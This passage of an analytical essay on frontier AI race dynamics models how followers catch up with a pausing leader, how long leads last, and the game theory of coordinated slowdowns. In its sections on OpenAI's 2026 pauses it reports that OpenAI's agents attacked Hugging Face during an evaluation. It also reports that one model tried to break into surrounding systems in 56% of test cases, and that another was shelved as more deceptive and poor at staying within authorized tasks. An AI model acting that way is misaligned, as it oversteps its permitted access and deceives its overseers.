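| δ | Share of the gap that diffusion closes | 10.6% a month |

Because of the square root in the leader's equation, quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research. The last term of the follower's equation is diffusion, which is large when the gap is wide and falls to zero once the follower catches up. At the start, diffusion adds about 0.0062 a month to the follower's capability, or 81% of its progress, and the follower's own research adds 0.0014.

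At the same capability and date, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed. Since research speed scales with the square root of compute, this corresponds to only 1.7% of the leader's compute (0.131² ≈ 0.017).

If the follower has no diffusion at all, its catch-up time has a simple formula:

$$T = \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\left(1 + \frac{1 - e^{-\gamma L}}{\kappa}\right)$$

Here L is the lag in months and κ is the speed of the follower's own research relative to the leader's. The table compares followers that all start six months behind a leader that stops. The last row applies the formula to the follower from the main case.

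| Diffusion's share of initial progress | Own research relative to leader's | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 81% (main case) | 13% | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 months |
| None | 71% | 6.0 months |
| None, with equal compute | 100% | 4.4 months |
| None, with the main case's own research | 13% | About 20 months |

Diffusion helps any given follower. Without it, the follower in the main case would need about 20 months to catch up instead of 12. But if two followers are equally far behind and moving equally fast, the one that depends more on diffusion takes longer to catch a leader that has stopped.

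The 81% is inferred from a judgment rather than measured. The AI Futures Project, Lifland's forecasting group, judged that a follower about six months behind would need roughly 12 months to catch up, and *Agreements Have a Clock* calculates how much diffusion would make both figures true. In a simpler version of the model with the same 12 months, diffusion's share would fall from 94% to 58% if the lag were eight months instead of four.

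The implied compute ratio also looks low. By the earlier estimate, a Chinese frontier developer would have about 16% of OpenAI's compute. The square root of 16% is 40%, which is close to the table row with a catch-up time of 7.6 months. Chinese developers might get less research out of each chip, but the 12-month figure may well be too favorable to the leader.

### Why overtaking is harder than catching up

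The simpler version of the model, which assumes constant research speeds, is easier to apply to the capabilities index. Suppose a follower has been keeping pace with the leader from 7 points behind, which is six months at 14 points a year. If it would take 12 months to catch up once the leader stopped, its own research must be supplying about 2.8 points a year and diffusion the other 11.2. The table shows what happens when the leader stops.

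| Months after the leader stops | Gap | Follower's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 points | 14.0 points a year |
| 3 | 4.1 points | 9.4 points a year |
| 6 | 2.2 points | 6.3 points a year |
| 9 | 0.9 points | 4.2 points a year |
| 12 | 0 | 2.8 points a year |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months, then slows because there is less left to learn from the leader. Once it catches up, it can improve only through its own research, which depends heavily on compute. It would need about eight more months to get 2 points ahead, or between four and five if its research capacity doubled every year. A follower that kept gaining 14 points a year from its own research would catch up in six months and be 2 points ahead less than two months later.

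The difference is even larger if the leader slows down instead of stopping. If the leader gains ν points a year, the gap moves toward

$$G^* = \frac{\nu - a}{\delta}$$

where a and δ are now yearly rates, 2.8 points and about 1.6. With Lab A's speed of 6 points a year, the gap shrinks from 7 points to about 2 and stays there. The follower never overtakes, and it ends up gaining 6 points a year as well. In the worked example, by contrast, a rival that started 10 points behind and kept its speed passed Lab A within a year. A leader whose followers depend on it this much can slow all of them by slowing itself.

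In the full model, the leader keeps its lead even if it puts only 0.86% of its compute into capability research, instead of the usual 50%. The 0.86% figure depends on the assumption that the follower's own research is worth 1.7% of the leader's compute, so the leader would need to put in a much larger share to stay ahead of a stronger follower.

These results apply to a lab that slows alone only if it is well ahead of everyone else. The leader in the model is a whole country, so when it pauses, the follower has no better AI system left to learn from. In late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all close to the frontier, so a Chinese developer would lose most of what it gains through diffusion only if all three held back. The model also fixes the follower's research budget in advance, but a real follower could spend more when it sees a chance to lead.

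### Limiting release instead of training

A leader can also slow the spread of capabilities by keeping its best models to itself. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could control the pace of AI on its own, suggests that if Chinese progress depends on public American models, coordination among US labs might slow public capabilities everywhere while preserving the American lead.

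The same constant-speed numbers show how this differs from slower training.

| Leader's speed | Diffusion | Gap in the long run | Follower's speed in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | Normal | 7 points | 14 points a year |
| 14 points a year | Halved | 14 points | 14 points a year |
| 6 points a year | Normal | 2 points | 6 points a year |
| 6 points a year | Halved | 4 points | 6 points a year |

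If the leader halves diffusion but keeps training at full speed, the follower's progress drops to about 8 points a year at first. As the gap widens, the follower has more to learn from the leader, and its pace gradually returns to 14 points a year, though it remains further behind. If the leader slows training instead, both developers slow down and the gap narrows. Limited release may work better in reality than in this model, because a follower can't distill a model it has no access to, however large the gap.

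Anyone who mainly wants the leader to stay ahead would prefer limited release. But limited release doesn't keep advances at the frontier small, and rivals can still learn from the leader in some ways. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview without giving the public access, so rivals still learned that such a model was possible. Researchers who leave a lab also know about its unreleased models.

Even a large cut in diffusion delays followers only modestly. In the full version of *Agreements Have a Clock*, halving diffusion lengthens the time a follower takes to catch a paused leader from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, which is roughly what chip controls might do, lengthens it to 13.5 months.

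### Rivals that don't need the leader

A lab's closest competitors have their own ideas and nearly as many chips. In the model, a follower that starts six months behind with equal compute catches a paused leader in 4.4 months, because it has more compute than the leader had at the same stage. A follower close behind also has less to learn from the leader. The near rival in the worked example started 3 points behind and gained 15 points a year. At the diffusion rate above, only about 5 of those 15 points would come from Lab A, and none once the rival caught up, so Lab A's restraint would delay that rival slightly at most.

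Even close competitors use each other's discoveries, as the quick spread of reasoning models showed. But leaders also learn from followers. *America First* notes that US labs have adopted several techniques that Chinese developers pioneered. Arbel and Tokson think o1 gave Chinese labs a better chance to innovate, because it shifted the competition from training scale toward better algorithms.

Followers can also choose to depend less on the leader. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models that year and accepted slower progress as a result. If American models stopped improving, other Chinese developers would have more reason to fund their own research. The model therefore probably overstates how much a leader's restraint would slow followers over several years.

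### How to measure dependence

*America First* proposes a useful measure, the share of each non-US release that derives from the public capabilities of US models. The developers of those releases could estimate part of this share fairly easily by training two small models, one with a US model's outputs and one without, and comparing the results. But they have little reason to publish the answer, and the test would miss what they learned from papers, former employees and the success of o1.

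Outsiders have to rely on comparisons. They could check whether ByteDance falls behind developers that distill, although ByteDance also differs from them in money and staff. They could also look for a slowdown among Chinese developers after Anthropic's latest countermeasures, but the November chip rule followed so closely that the two effects would be hard to separate.

The model predicts that a follower relying on diffusion will gain less with each release as it approaches the best public model, which gives another test. If a follower still gains just as much when it is only a point or two behind, its own research is probably strong enough to take it past a leader that holds back.

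## How quickly have rivals passed labs that held back?

The speeds in these models are partly guesses, so it helps to look at what happened when real labs held something back. Rivals also pass labs that hold nothing back, so any effect of restraint has to be measured against how long a lead normally lasts.

### How long leads normally last

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year from March 2023, the longest lead so far. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest, at just over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder reported that the lead changed hands 17 times between early 2024 and July 2026, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks.

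The seven-week figure understates how long labs take to pass their rivals, because it includes lead changes within one company. Epoch AI's release table, published in September, lists 17 models that took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and eight of them were OpenAI models that replaced other OpenAI models. The table below covers the same dates but counts only changes from one lab to another.

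| Lab in front | From | Until | Days | Passed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 14, 2023 | February 29, 2024 | 352 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | February 29, 2024 | April 9, 2024 | 40 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | April 9, 2024 | June 20, 2024 | 72 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | June 20, 2024 | September 12, 2024 | 84 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | September 12, 2024 | March 31, 2025 | 200 | Google |
| Google | March 31, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 16 | OpenAI |
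| OpenAI | April 16, 2025 | November 18, 2025 | 216 | Google |
| Google | November 18, 2025 | December 11, 2025 | 23 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | December 11, 2025 | June 9, 2026 | 180 | Anthropic |

After GPT-4, the median lab stayed in front for 78 days, or about 11 weeks. OpenAI's leads lasted between 10 and 31 weeks, while Anthropic's and Google's lasted between two and 12. If leads end at a constant rate, the chance that a rival passes the leader within w weeks is roughly

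$$P = 1 - 2^{-w/11}$$

This gives 12% for two weeks, 40% for eight and 56% for three months. A lab that pauses for eight weeks and loses its lead might well have lost it anyway. (Eight leads are not many to fit a rate to, and OpenAI's were clearly longer than the others, so these percentages are only a guide.)

Some of the changes in the lead may not be real either, because the margins are small and the scores get revised. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points. Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points in the September table, but an earlier version of Epoch AI's data had GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3. Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, so a new test result for one model can change the scores of others.

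As leads have shortened, the jumps between leading models have shrunk too, mostly because each year's gain is divided among more models. If the frontier rises 14 points a year and a new model takes the lead every seven weeks, the average jump is about 1.9 points. The 11 leaders from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Fable 5 gained 1.8 points on average, compared with more than 6 each for o1-mini and o1. Six of the 11 still gained more than 2 points, though one only just did. Ordinary competition would therefore have broken Lab A's cap about once every three months.

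### Released models and existing models

These are all public release dates. Epoch AI needs results from at least four benchmarks before it gives a model a general score, and outsiders can rarely test a model without access to it.

Epoch AI dates the publication of o3, o1's successor, to December 20, 2024, three days after the full o1 came out, but OpenAI didn't release o3 until April 2025. For most of o1's three-month lead, OpenAI already had a better model. Google took the public lead in March 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 2.4 points lower than o3 did two weeks later. OpenAI kept working on o3 before releasing it, so it isn't certain which lab had the best model that March.

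Released models still lagged behind unreleased ones in September 2026. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on a Thursday. The following Tuesday, it revealed that a more powerful unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

Lead durations therefore depend on both how fast rivals train better models and how soon they release them. If a lab keeps a finished model private, the index can show a rival passing that lab even though no rival has trained a better model.

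### How far behind open-weight models are

A lab that held back for long enough would also have to consider open-weight models. Estimates of how far these models trail the best closed ones range from three to seven months.

| Estimate | Date | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, overall | May 2026 | 4 months | Average since January on the general index |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | 4–7 months | Range given by the Institute |
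| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Cybersecurity only |
| Raschka | December 2026 | 3 months | Best open model on that date, on scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis |

Part of the difference comes from what the tests cover. Epoch AI's separate cybersecurity index includes many benchmarks that its general index leaves out. Developers of open-weight models may also tune them harder for well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence of this and warns that the general gap could be larger than it looks. Such tuning probably affects a specialized index less, which would fit the longer lag on the cybersecurity index.

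The measured lag also depends on the date, because it shrinks on the day a strong open-weight model comes out and then grows until the next one. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the first closed model to score higher, o1, was 34 days old. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the closed model it was compared with, o3, was almost seven months old. An average over several months smooths out these swings, but a figure for a single day, like Raschka's, depends on which models had just come out.

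Even Epoch AI's own two averages, a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points, don't match. The 8-point gap is about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and at 14 points a year it equals nearly seven months of progress. The frontier rose faster in early 2026, at about 18 points a year between December and April, but even at that rate 8 points takes a little over five months. The rest of the discrepancy probably comes from how Epoch AI matches each open model with a closed one.

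The choice among these estimates makes little difference to the two cases below. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Chinese models lag behind the United States by a similar amount. No open-weight model has led the index since GPT-4 came out, and neither of the training pauses OpenAI has announced is known to have lasted three months. Developers of open-weight models therefore had no time to pass anyone, and the only rivals that could were the other leading labs.

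### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and gave only selected organizations access to it. This restricted the model's release, but Anthropic's staff could still work with it, and the decision did not limit what the company trained next.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests on expert-level cybersecurity tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference too small to show which was better. By this test, customers could use a rival's model about as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding, within weeks of Anthropic announcing it.

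Epoch AI later found a larger gap between the two models. Mythos Preview isn't in Epoch's general release table, but the comparison of Chinese and American models that converted Anthropic's own scores allows a rough estimate of its score. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157 in July, and by that comparison Moonshot would need almost nine months to match Mythos Preview. At 14 points a year, that would put Mythos Preview at roughly 165 to 168. The table lists the main models that followed.

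| Model | Developer | Released in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 23 | 161.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | May 28 | 157.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 9 | 162.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | July 9 | 161.1 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 16 | 157.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | July 24 | 161.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 3 | 166 |

The first rival model in that range on general capability is GPT-6 Astra, which came about five months after Anthropic's announcement. So a rival matched Mythos Preview within the month on cybersecurity, but not until September on general capability. The cybersecurity result is probably more relevant to Anthropic's decision, because hacking was the reason for the restriction. The five-month figure is also less certain, since it depends on a converted score and an extrapolation.

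If the estimate is roughly right, the largest step of the period is also missing from the public record. The best released model in early April was GPT-5.4 Pro, at 158.6. Mythos Preview, which its lab had trained but was holding back, would have been 6 to 10 points higher, outside the range of Epoch AI's trend for that month. OpenAI must have nearly finished GPT-5.5 by then, and the step is 3 to 6 points if measured from GPT-5.5 Pro. Either way, it is larger than any frontier step on the public record between o1 and Fable 5.

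Meanwhile, Anthropic seemed to have fallen behind. Its best public model in late April, Claude Opus 4.7, scored almost 6 points below GPT-5.5 Pro.

Limits on release also make the scores harder to interpret. Fable 5 was open to the public, but it passed some sensitive requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in one set of tests. Programmers who used the model directly got a refusal instead, unless they turned on the fallback. Each evaluator had to decide whether to score Fable 5 alone or the combination that customers received. Anthropic didn't release the related Mythos 5 publicly, and no outsider could evaluate it independently.

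The case gives no evidence on how rivals react to restraint. GPT-5.5 came out within weeks of the announcement, so it was already in training and can't have been a response. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have changed the timing of its later releases if Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on sale. As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic kept training at full speed, so the case also doesn't test whether small training steps by one lab hold the frontier back.

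### OpenAI's slowdown in August

OpenAI came closer to testing that in the summer of 2026, when it restrained training as well as release. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first time a frontier lab publicly slowed a model because of cybersecurity concerns.

There were two reasons. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Then, on August 7, the company said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its safety framework, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. (Astra itself had no part in the July attack.)

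OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown. Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs continued under stricter controls.

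The company restarted the large run on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on September 1. The hold on the large run began no earlier than the July attack and no later than August 18, so it lasted between ten days and about eight weeks.

Part of OpenAI's slowdown was permanent, because automated monitors now watch its models during training. OpenAI estimates that they add about 20% to the compute used for the inference they monitor. If the monitors run on the same chips, reinforcement learning that used to take ten weeks could take up to 12, so they could add as much time as the two-week pause did. The overhead varies between workloads, and OpenAI can rent more chips to make up for it. The pause got most of the attention, but the monitors may eventually slow OpenAI down more.

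OpenAI and Anthropic had both supported a joint statement on pacing, but only OpenAI was pausing training. On August 14, Anthropic said that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

Anthropic's Fable 5 had held the public lead since June, less than a point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, but OpenAI also had Astra in private.

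| Date in 2026 | Event | Score |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face; a two-week training pause follows | – |
| August 7 | OpenAI says it will slow Astra's development | – |
| August 14 | Anthropic says it need not pause | – |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarts its large run | – |
| September 3 | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra | 166, later 169 |
| September 25 | OpenAI pauses training again | – |
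| Late September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Not public |
| November 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |
| November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | In the top two |

### What rivals did with the time

No rival used the slowdown to leap ahead. Between the July attack and the end of August, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek all released models, but none of the ones listed in Epoch AI's September table came within 5 points of Fable 5. Anthropic's Fable 5.1, released by early September, scored 164, about 1.5 points above Fable 5.

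Then OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Lee put it at 166, about 4 points above OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 162, and 2 points above Fable 5.1, the previous frontier. The largest frontier advance around the slowdown therefore came from the lab that had slowed down, and it was ordinary in size.

Fortune (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who said that the pause and the extra safety work had delayed Astra by "a certain number of weeks". The delay probably lengthened Anthropic's lead, which lasted 86 days, from June 9 to September 3, two days longer than any earlier lead by a lab other than OpenAI. If Astra had come out three weeks earlier, the lead would have lasted 65 days.

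Even September 3 is a slightly arbitrary date, because access was limited. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI first released the model only to businesses, so that they could fix their vulnerabilities, and likens this to Anthropic's handling of Mythos.

It also isn't clear that Astra took the lead. Willison (2026) quotes the first result from Artificial Analysis, which put Astra level with GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 points below Fable 5.1. A week later, Artificial Analysis (2026) had Astra 6 points above Sol and tied with Fable 5.1. Astra still trailed Fable 5.1 by 3 points on Epoch AI's software engineering index. A small change in testing method can shift the measured gap between models more than several weeks of restraint can.

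OpenAI did benefit from the pause. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation its agents were running when they attacked Hugging Face. The test gave models tempting opportunities to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in on 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The pause doesn't explain all of this improvement, because OpenAI describes Astra's alignment as the result of several long-running projects. The comparison also relies on OpenAI's own test.

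Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing should mean giving safety work as much time as it needs. On that view, a rival's progress during a pause matters less than whether the safety work got done.

Outsiders can't easily check the stated reason for a pause. The Chinese business outlet 第一财经 (2026) reported comments from users who suspected the pause was marketing, or who worried that labs would start to explain disappointing training runs as safety pauses. Investors were unhappy with OpenAI's growth that month, which gave the company some reason to avoid delays but also some reason to find a respectable explanation for them. The July attack and the Astra test results make the safety explanation credible in this case. Suspicion would be harder to answer if a future pause had no public incident behind it.

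### The shelved model and the step in November

Altman said in August that OpenAI still expected to release a new model soon and that the pause would affect later releases. If the pause weakened OpenAI's position, the effect should therefore have appeared in the autumn, but by then the company was holding back again. It stopped training its latest models on September 25, and within days it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks.

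Shelving GPT-6.1 restrained release, while the pause restrained training. The two overlapped, so no later result can be traced to one of them alone.

This time a rival took a larger step. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9 at 174, 5 points above GPT-6 Astra and 2.5 times Lab A's cap. By these dates, OpenAI's lead had lasted 67 days, shorter than any of its earlier leads but only five days shorter than the one in spring 2024. That is well within what the base rate would predict for a typical lab.

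Anthropic released Fable 5.2 only 45 days after OpenAI's second pause, and a frontier model takes months to train, test and release. Anthropic had almost certainly begun work on the model before the pause and may have begun before August. It would probably have released much the same model on much the same date if OpenAI had carried on. The release is therefore probably not a case like the worked example, where a rival jumps ahead because one lab holds back.

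OpenAI's restraint may still have made the step look larger. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have scored 172, an October release would have meant that Fable 5.2 raised the public frontier by 2 points instead of 5. The true frontier, which includes unreleased models, would have risen by 2 points either way. Since GPT-6.1's actual score isn't public, the 5-point step is best treated as an upper estimate of the true step. Unreleased models at other labs could lower it further.

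OpenAI was level again, or close to it, within weeks. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) names GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 as the top two models on Epoch AI's index. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark, which covers 11 fields from chip design to law, but find it weak at software engineering.

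If GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2's 174, OpenAI's public models improved by 5 points in under three months, slightly more than the previous gain of 4 points. OpenAI's staff had GPT-6.1 in between, so they saw the improvement in two smaller steps, while customers and outside researchers got it all at once. Skipping a release for safety reasons makes the next one a bigger jump for the public, but not for the lab's own staff.

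### How long a pause would have to be to show up

Both of OpenAI's pauses were too short for the index to detect. If the whole industry had stopped for w weeks, the frontier would have ended up lower by about

$$14 \times \frac{w}{52} \text{ points}$$

At this rate, two weeks of progress is 0.5 points, while Epoch AI's 90% interval for Fable 5 is more than 6 points wide. OpenAI's large run can have been on hold for at most eight weeks. That would have set OpenAI back 2.2 points if all progress had stopped, but most of it continued.

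Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to models released up to June, before the slowdown, predicts a leading score of 165.3 for September 3, with a 90% range from 162.0 to 170.8. Astra scored 166, almost exactly on the line. The next leading model would have scored below the range only if the frontier had fallen more than about 3.3 points behind the trend, or 12 weeks of progress.

In November the frontier was, if anything, ahead of the trend. Fable 5.2 scored higher than the line predicts for its release date, which is about 168, with an upper limit of 174. But Astra's score had risen by 3 points since September as new test results came in. If Fable 5.2's score includes a similar shift, it would be about 171 on the September scale, well within the range. The scores therefore provide no evidence that OpenAI's restraint slowed the frontier, though they couldn't have revealed a small effect.

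A comparison case would help more than a better index. The ideal case would be two similar labs that exchanged no ideas or customers, only one of which paused. Anthropic is the only real candidate for the lab that didn't pause, but it differed from OpenAI in its models, revenue and compute, and it was also restricting some of its own models at the time.

The dates of training runs would be easier to get. If labs published when each large run started, stopped and resumed, outsiders could at least exclude models that were already in training when a rival paused. OpenAI's two posts from the summer give the day its large run restarted but not the day it stopped.

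## Does having few developers make others likelier to slow down too?

We can't tell from the events of 2026 whether one lab's restraint leads others to slow down, because the rival models that followed were probably already in training. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, can at least show when slowing down would be in a rival's own interest.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

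Suppose two labs, A and B, share a market worth 100. If both race or both slow down, each earns 50. If only one races, it earns 80 and the other earns 20. There is some risk of a disaster that ruins both labs if either races, and none if both slow down. The table shows each lab's expected earnings at two levels of risk, with Lab A's first.

| Choices | Risk of 10% | Risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
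| A slows down, B races | 18, 72 | 10, 40 |
| A races, B slows down | 72, 18 | 40, 10 |
| Both race | 45, 45 | 25, 25 |

At 10% risk, Lab A earns more by racing, whether Lab B slows down (72 instead of 50) or races (45 instead of 18). The same is true of Lab B, so the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and earn 45 each, although they would have earned 50 each if both had slowed down.

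At 50% risk, Lab A still prefers to race if Lab B races, but it prefers to slow down if Lab B slows down, because a joint slowdown is worth 50 to it and racing alone is worth 40. This is an assurance game, in which neither lab wants to cheat on a joint slowdown but each needs to believe that the other will join. With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game once the risk passes 1 − 50/80, or 37.5%.

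In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin thinks the companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Their leaders have publicly offered to slow down if others do, which sounds more like an assurance game, where each lab prefers to slow down as long as the others do too. But a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would gain by making the same offer and then racing, so the offers alone don't show which game the labs are in.

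The number of labs matters in both games. In the assurance game, let q be the probability that Lab B slows down. Lab A does better by slowing down if

$$50q + 10(1-q) > 40q + 25(1-q)$$

which requires q to be above 60%. If there are several rivals and a single racer ruins the slowdown, the chance that all of them slow down has to exceed 60%. With two rivals acting independently, Lab A has to be 77% sure of each. With five, it has to be 90% sure of each.

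Racing alone is also more tempting when there are more labs. If five labs slow down together and share the market equally, each earns 20. If a lone racer could still take 80, the risk would have to exceed 75% before a lab preferred to slow down. A lone racer would probably win less against four rivals than against one, but it would also have a smaller share to lose.

### A leader that waits

Real labs can change speed at any time and watch what happens. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that do this while safety research advances at a fixed speed g, between zero and the firms' top speed of 1. A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Whenever the best model is ahead of safety research, a disaster can end both firms' profits. If the risk of disaster is a constant λ during those periods, the outcome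 depends on two thresholds.

| Risk | What is stable |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| λ between the two thresholds | Racing or pacing |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not constant racing |

In one of their examples, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1 and the risk is equivalent to a constant 0.9. Two firms that start level with safety research each earn 0.40, in the model's units, if they both keep pace with that research forever, and 0.345 if they race. But a leader that slows down against a rival that always races earns 0.340, slightly less than it would by racing from the start. Both firms would be better off if both kept pace with safety research, but neither can bring that about by itself.

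When pacing does work in this model, the leader first slows down or stops, the follower races until it draws level, and then both advance at the speed of safety research. A follower that keeps racing after the leader slows down may therefore still cooperate, and an observer can't tell whether it will until the two are level.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. The firms in the model care only about their own profits, and pacing would also be easier to sustain if they cared about harm to the public. The model has only two firms, so it doesn't show how adding more would change the result.

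### More teams, less caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a single race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI, and varies n. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the others.

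Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut only adds risk, at a cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If the formula gives more than 1, the team is at full safety. Adding teams reduces safety, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks. The table uses the paper's formulas for all three levels of knowledge, with μ = 2 and e = 1. At these values, teams' capabilities can differ by up to twice what a team gains by dropping every precaution.

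| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 6 | 67% | 71% | 72% |

Extra teams generally increase the danger, but they reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters far more than risk-taking. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. At μ = 10, for example, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

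In the table, knowing rivals' progress makes the race more dangerous, because a leader that knows the runner-up is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh conclude nearly the opposite. If firms can hide their progress until they release a model, one that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain. The conclusions differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model race only once, so they can't punish a rival for speeding up. Frontier labs compete again with every model, so the later paper is the better guide, unless the first lab to automate AI research wins for good.

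### Anthropic's case against pausing alone

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that developers with weaker safeguards would otherwise set the pace. It added to the argument in June with *When AI builds itself*, which reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Anthropic wants the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. It expects it would slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did too, in a way it could verify.

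Anthropic thinks a lone pause, by contrast, "accomplishes much less". One lab could pause immediately, but this would mainly create a new front-runner, and society would be no closer to deciding what to do. A worthwhile pause would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

"Expects" is weaker than "promises", and Anthropic has since become less keen on pausing. In September Amodei proposed coordinated pacing, which he distinguished from halting training. By November he called a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable. He still wanted to slow down, though, and Anthropic delayed its own pretraining by six weeks.

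The weakness of the June argument is that every lab can use it. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that each lab may think it is more careful than its competitors and decide to carry on. He doesn't think a lone pause would work either. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, asked all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused, and none could be confident that the others would.

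### The case for going first

Supporters of a lone pause reply that a sacrifice is more convincing than a letter. If a leading lab stopped capabilities research for three months, moved its staff to safety, let outsiders verify the pause, and asked its rivals to join, those rivals would have to explain why they were carrying on. Governments would also find it harder to dismiss the danger as marketing. Three months is short enough that distant competitors would gain little.

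Some evidence suggests that restraint gets a government's attention. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Anthropic's April disclosures about its unreleased Mythos model prompted the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry. But the model's hacking abilities were alarming in themselves, and the administration might have reacted just as strongly if Anthropic had released it.

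Competitors have quickly copied measures that require little sacrifice. Within a day of Amodei's September essay, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed that AI should slow down. OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, soon called for similar steps across the industry. Amodei says he speeds up such copying by asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. Mowshowitz likes the method but worries that recruits may name a practice just to fit in, which would mislead other companies about what matters to candidates.

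Expensive measures haven't spread in the same way. OpenAI's training pause in August didn't persuade Anthropic to pause. Critics of a lone pause also object that a lab can surprise the world only once, and that if nobody follows, it loses money and influence and its next warning is taken less seriously. A paused lab also has to keep its customers without improving its model. That makes a pause different from Anthropic's refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude, which is sometimes cited as proof that principle can be good for business. Customers who admire that refusal can still use a model that keeps improving.

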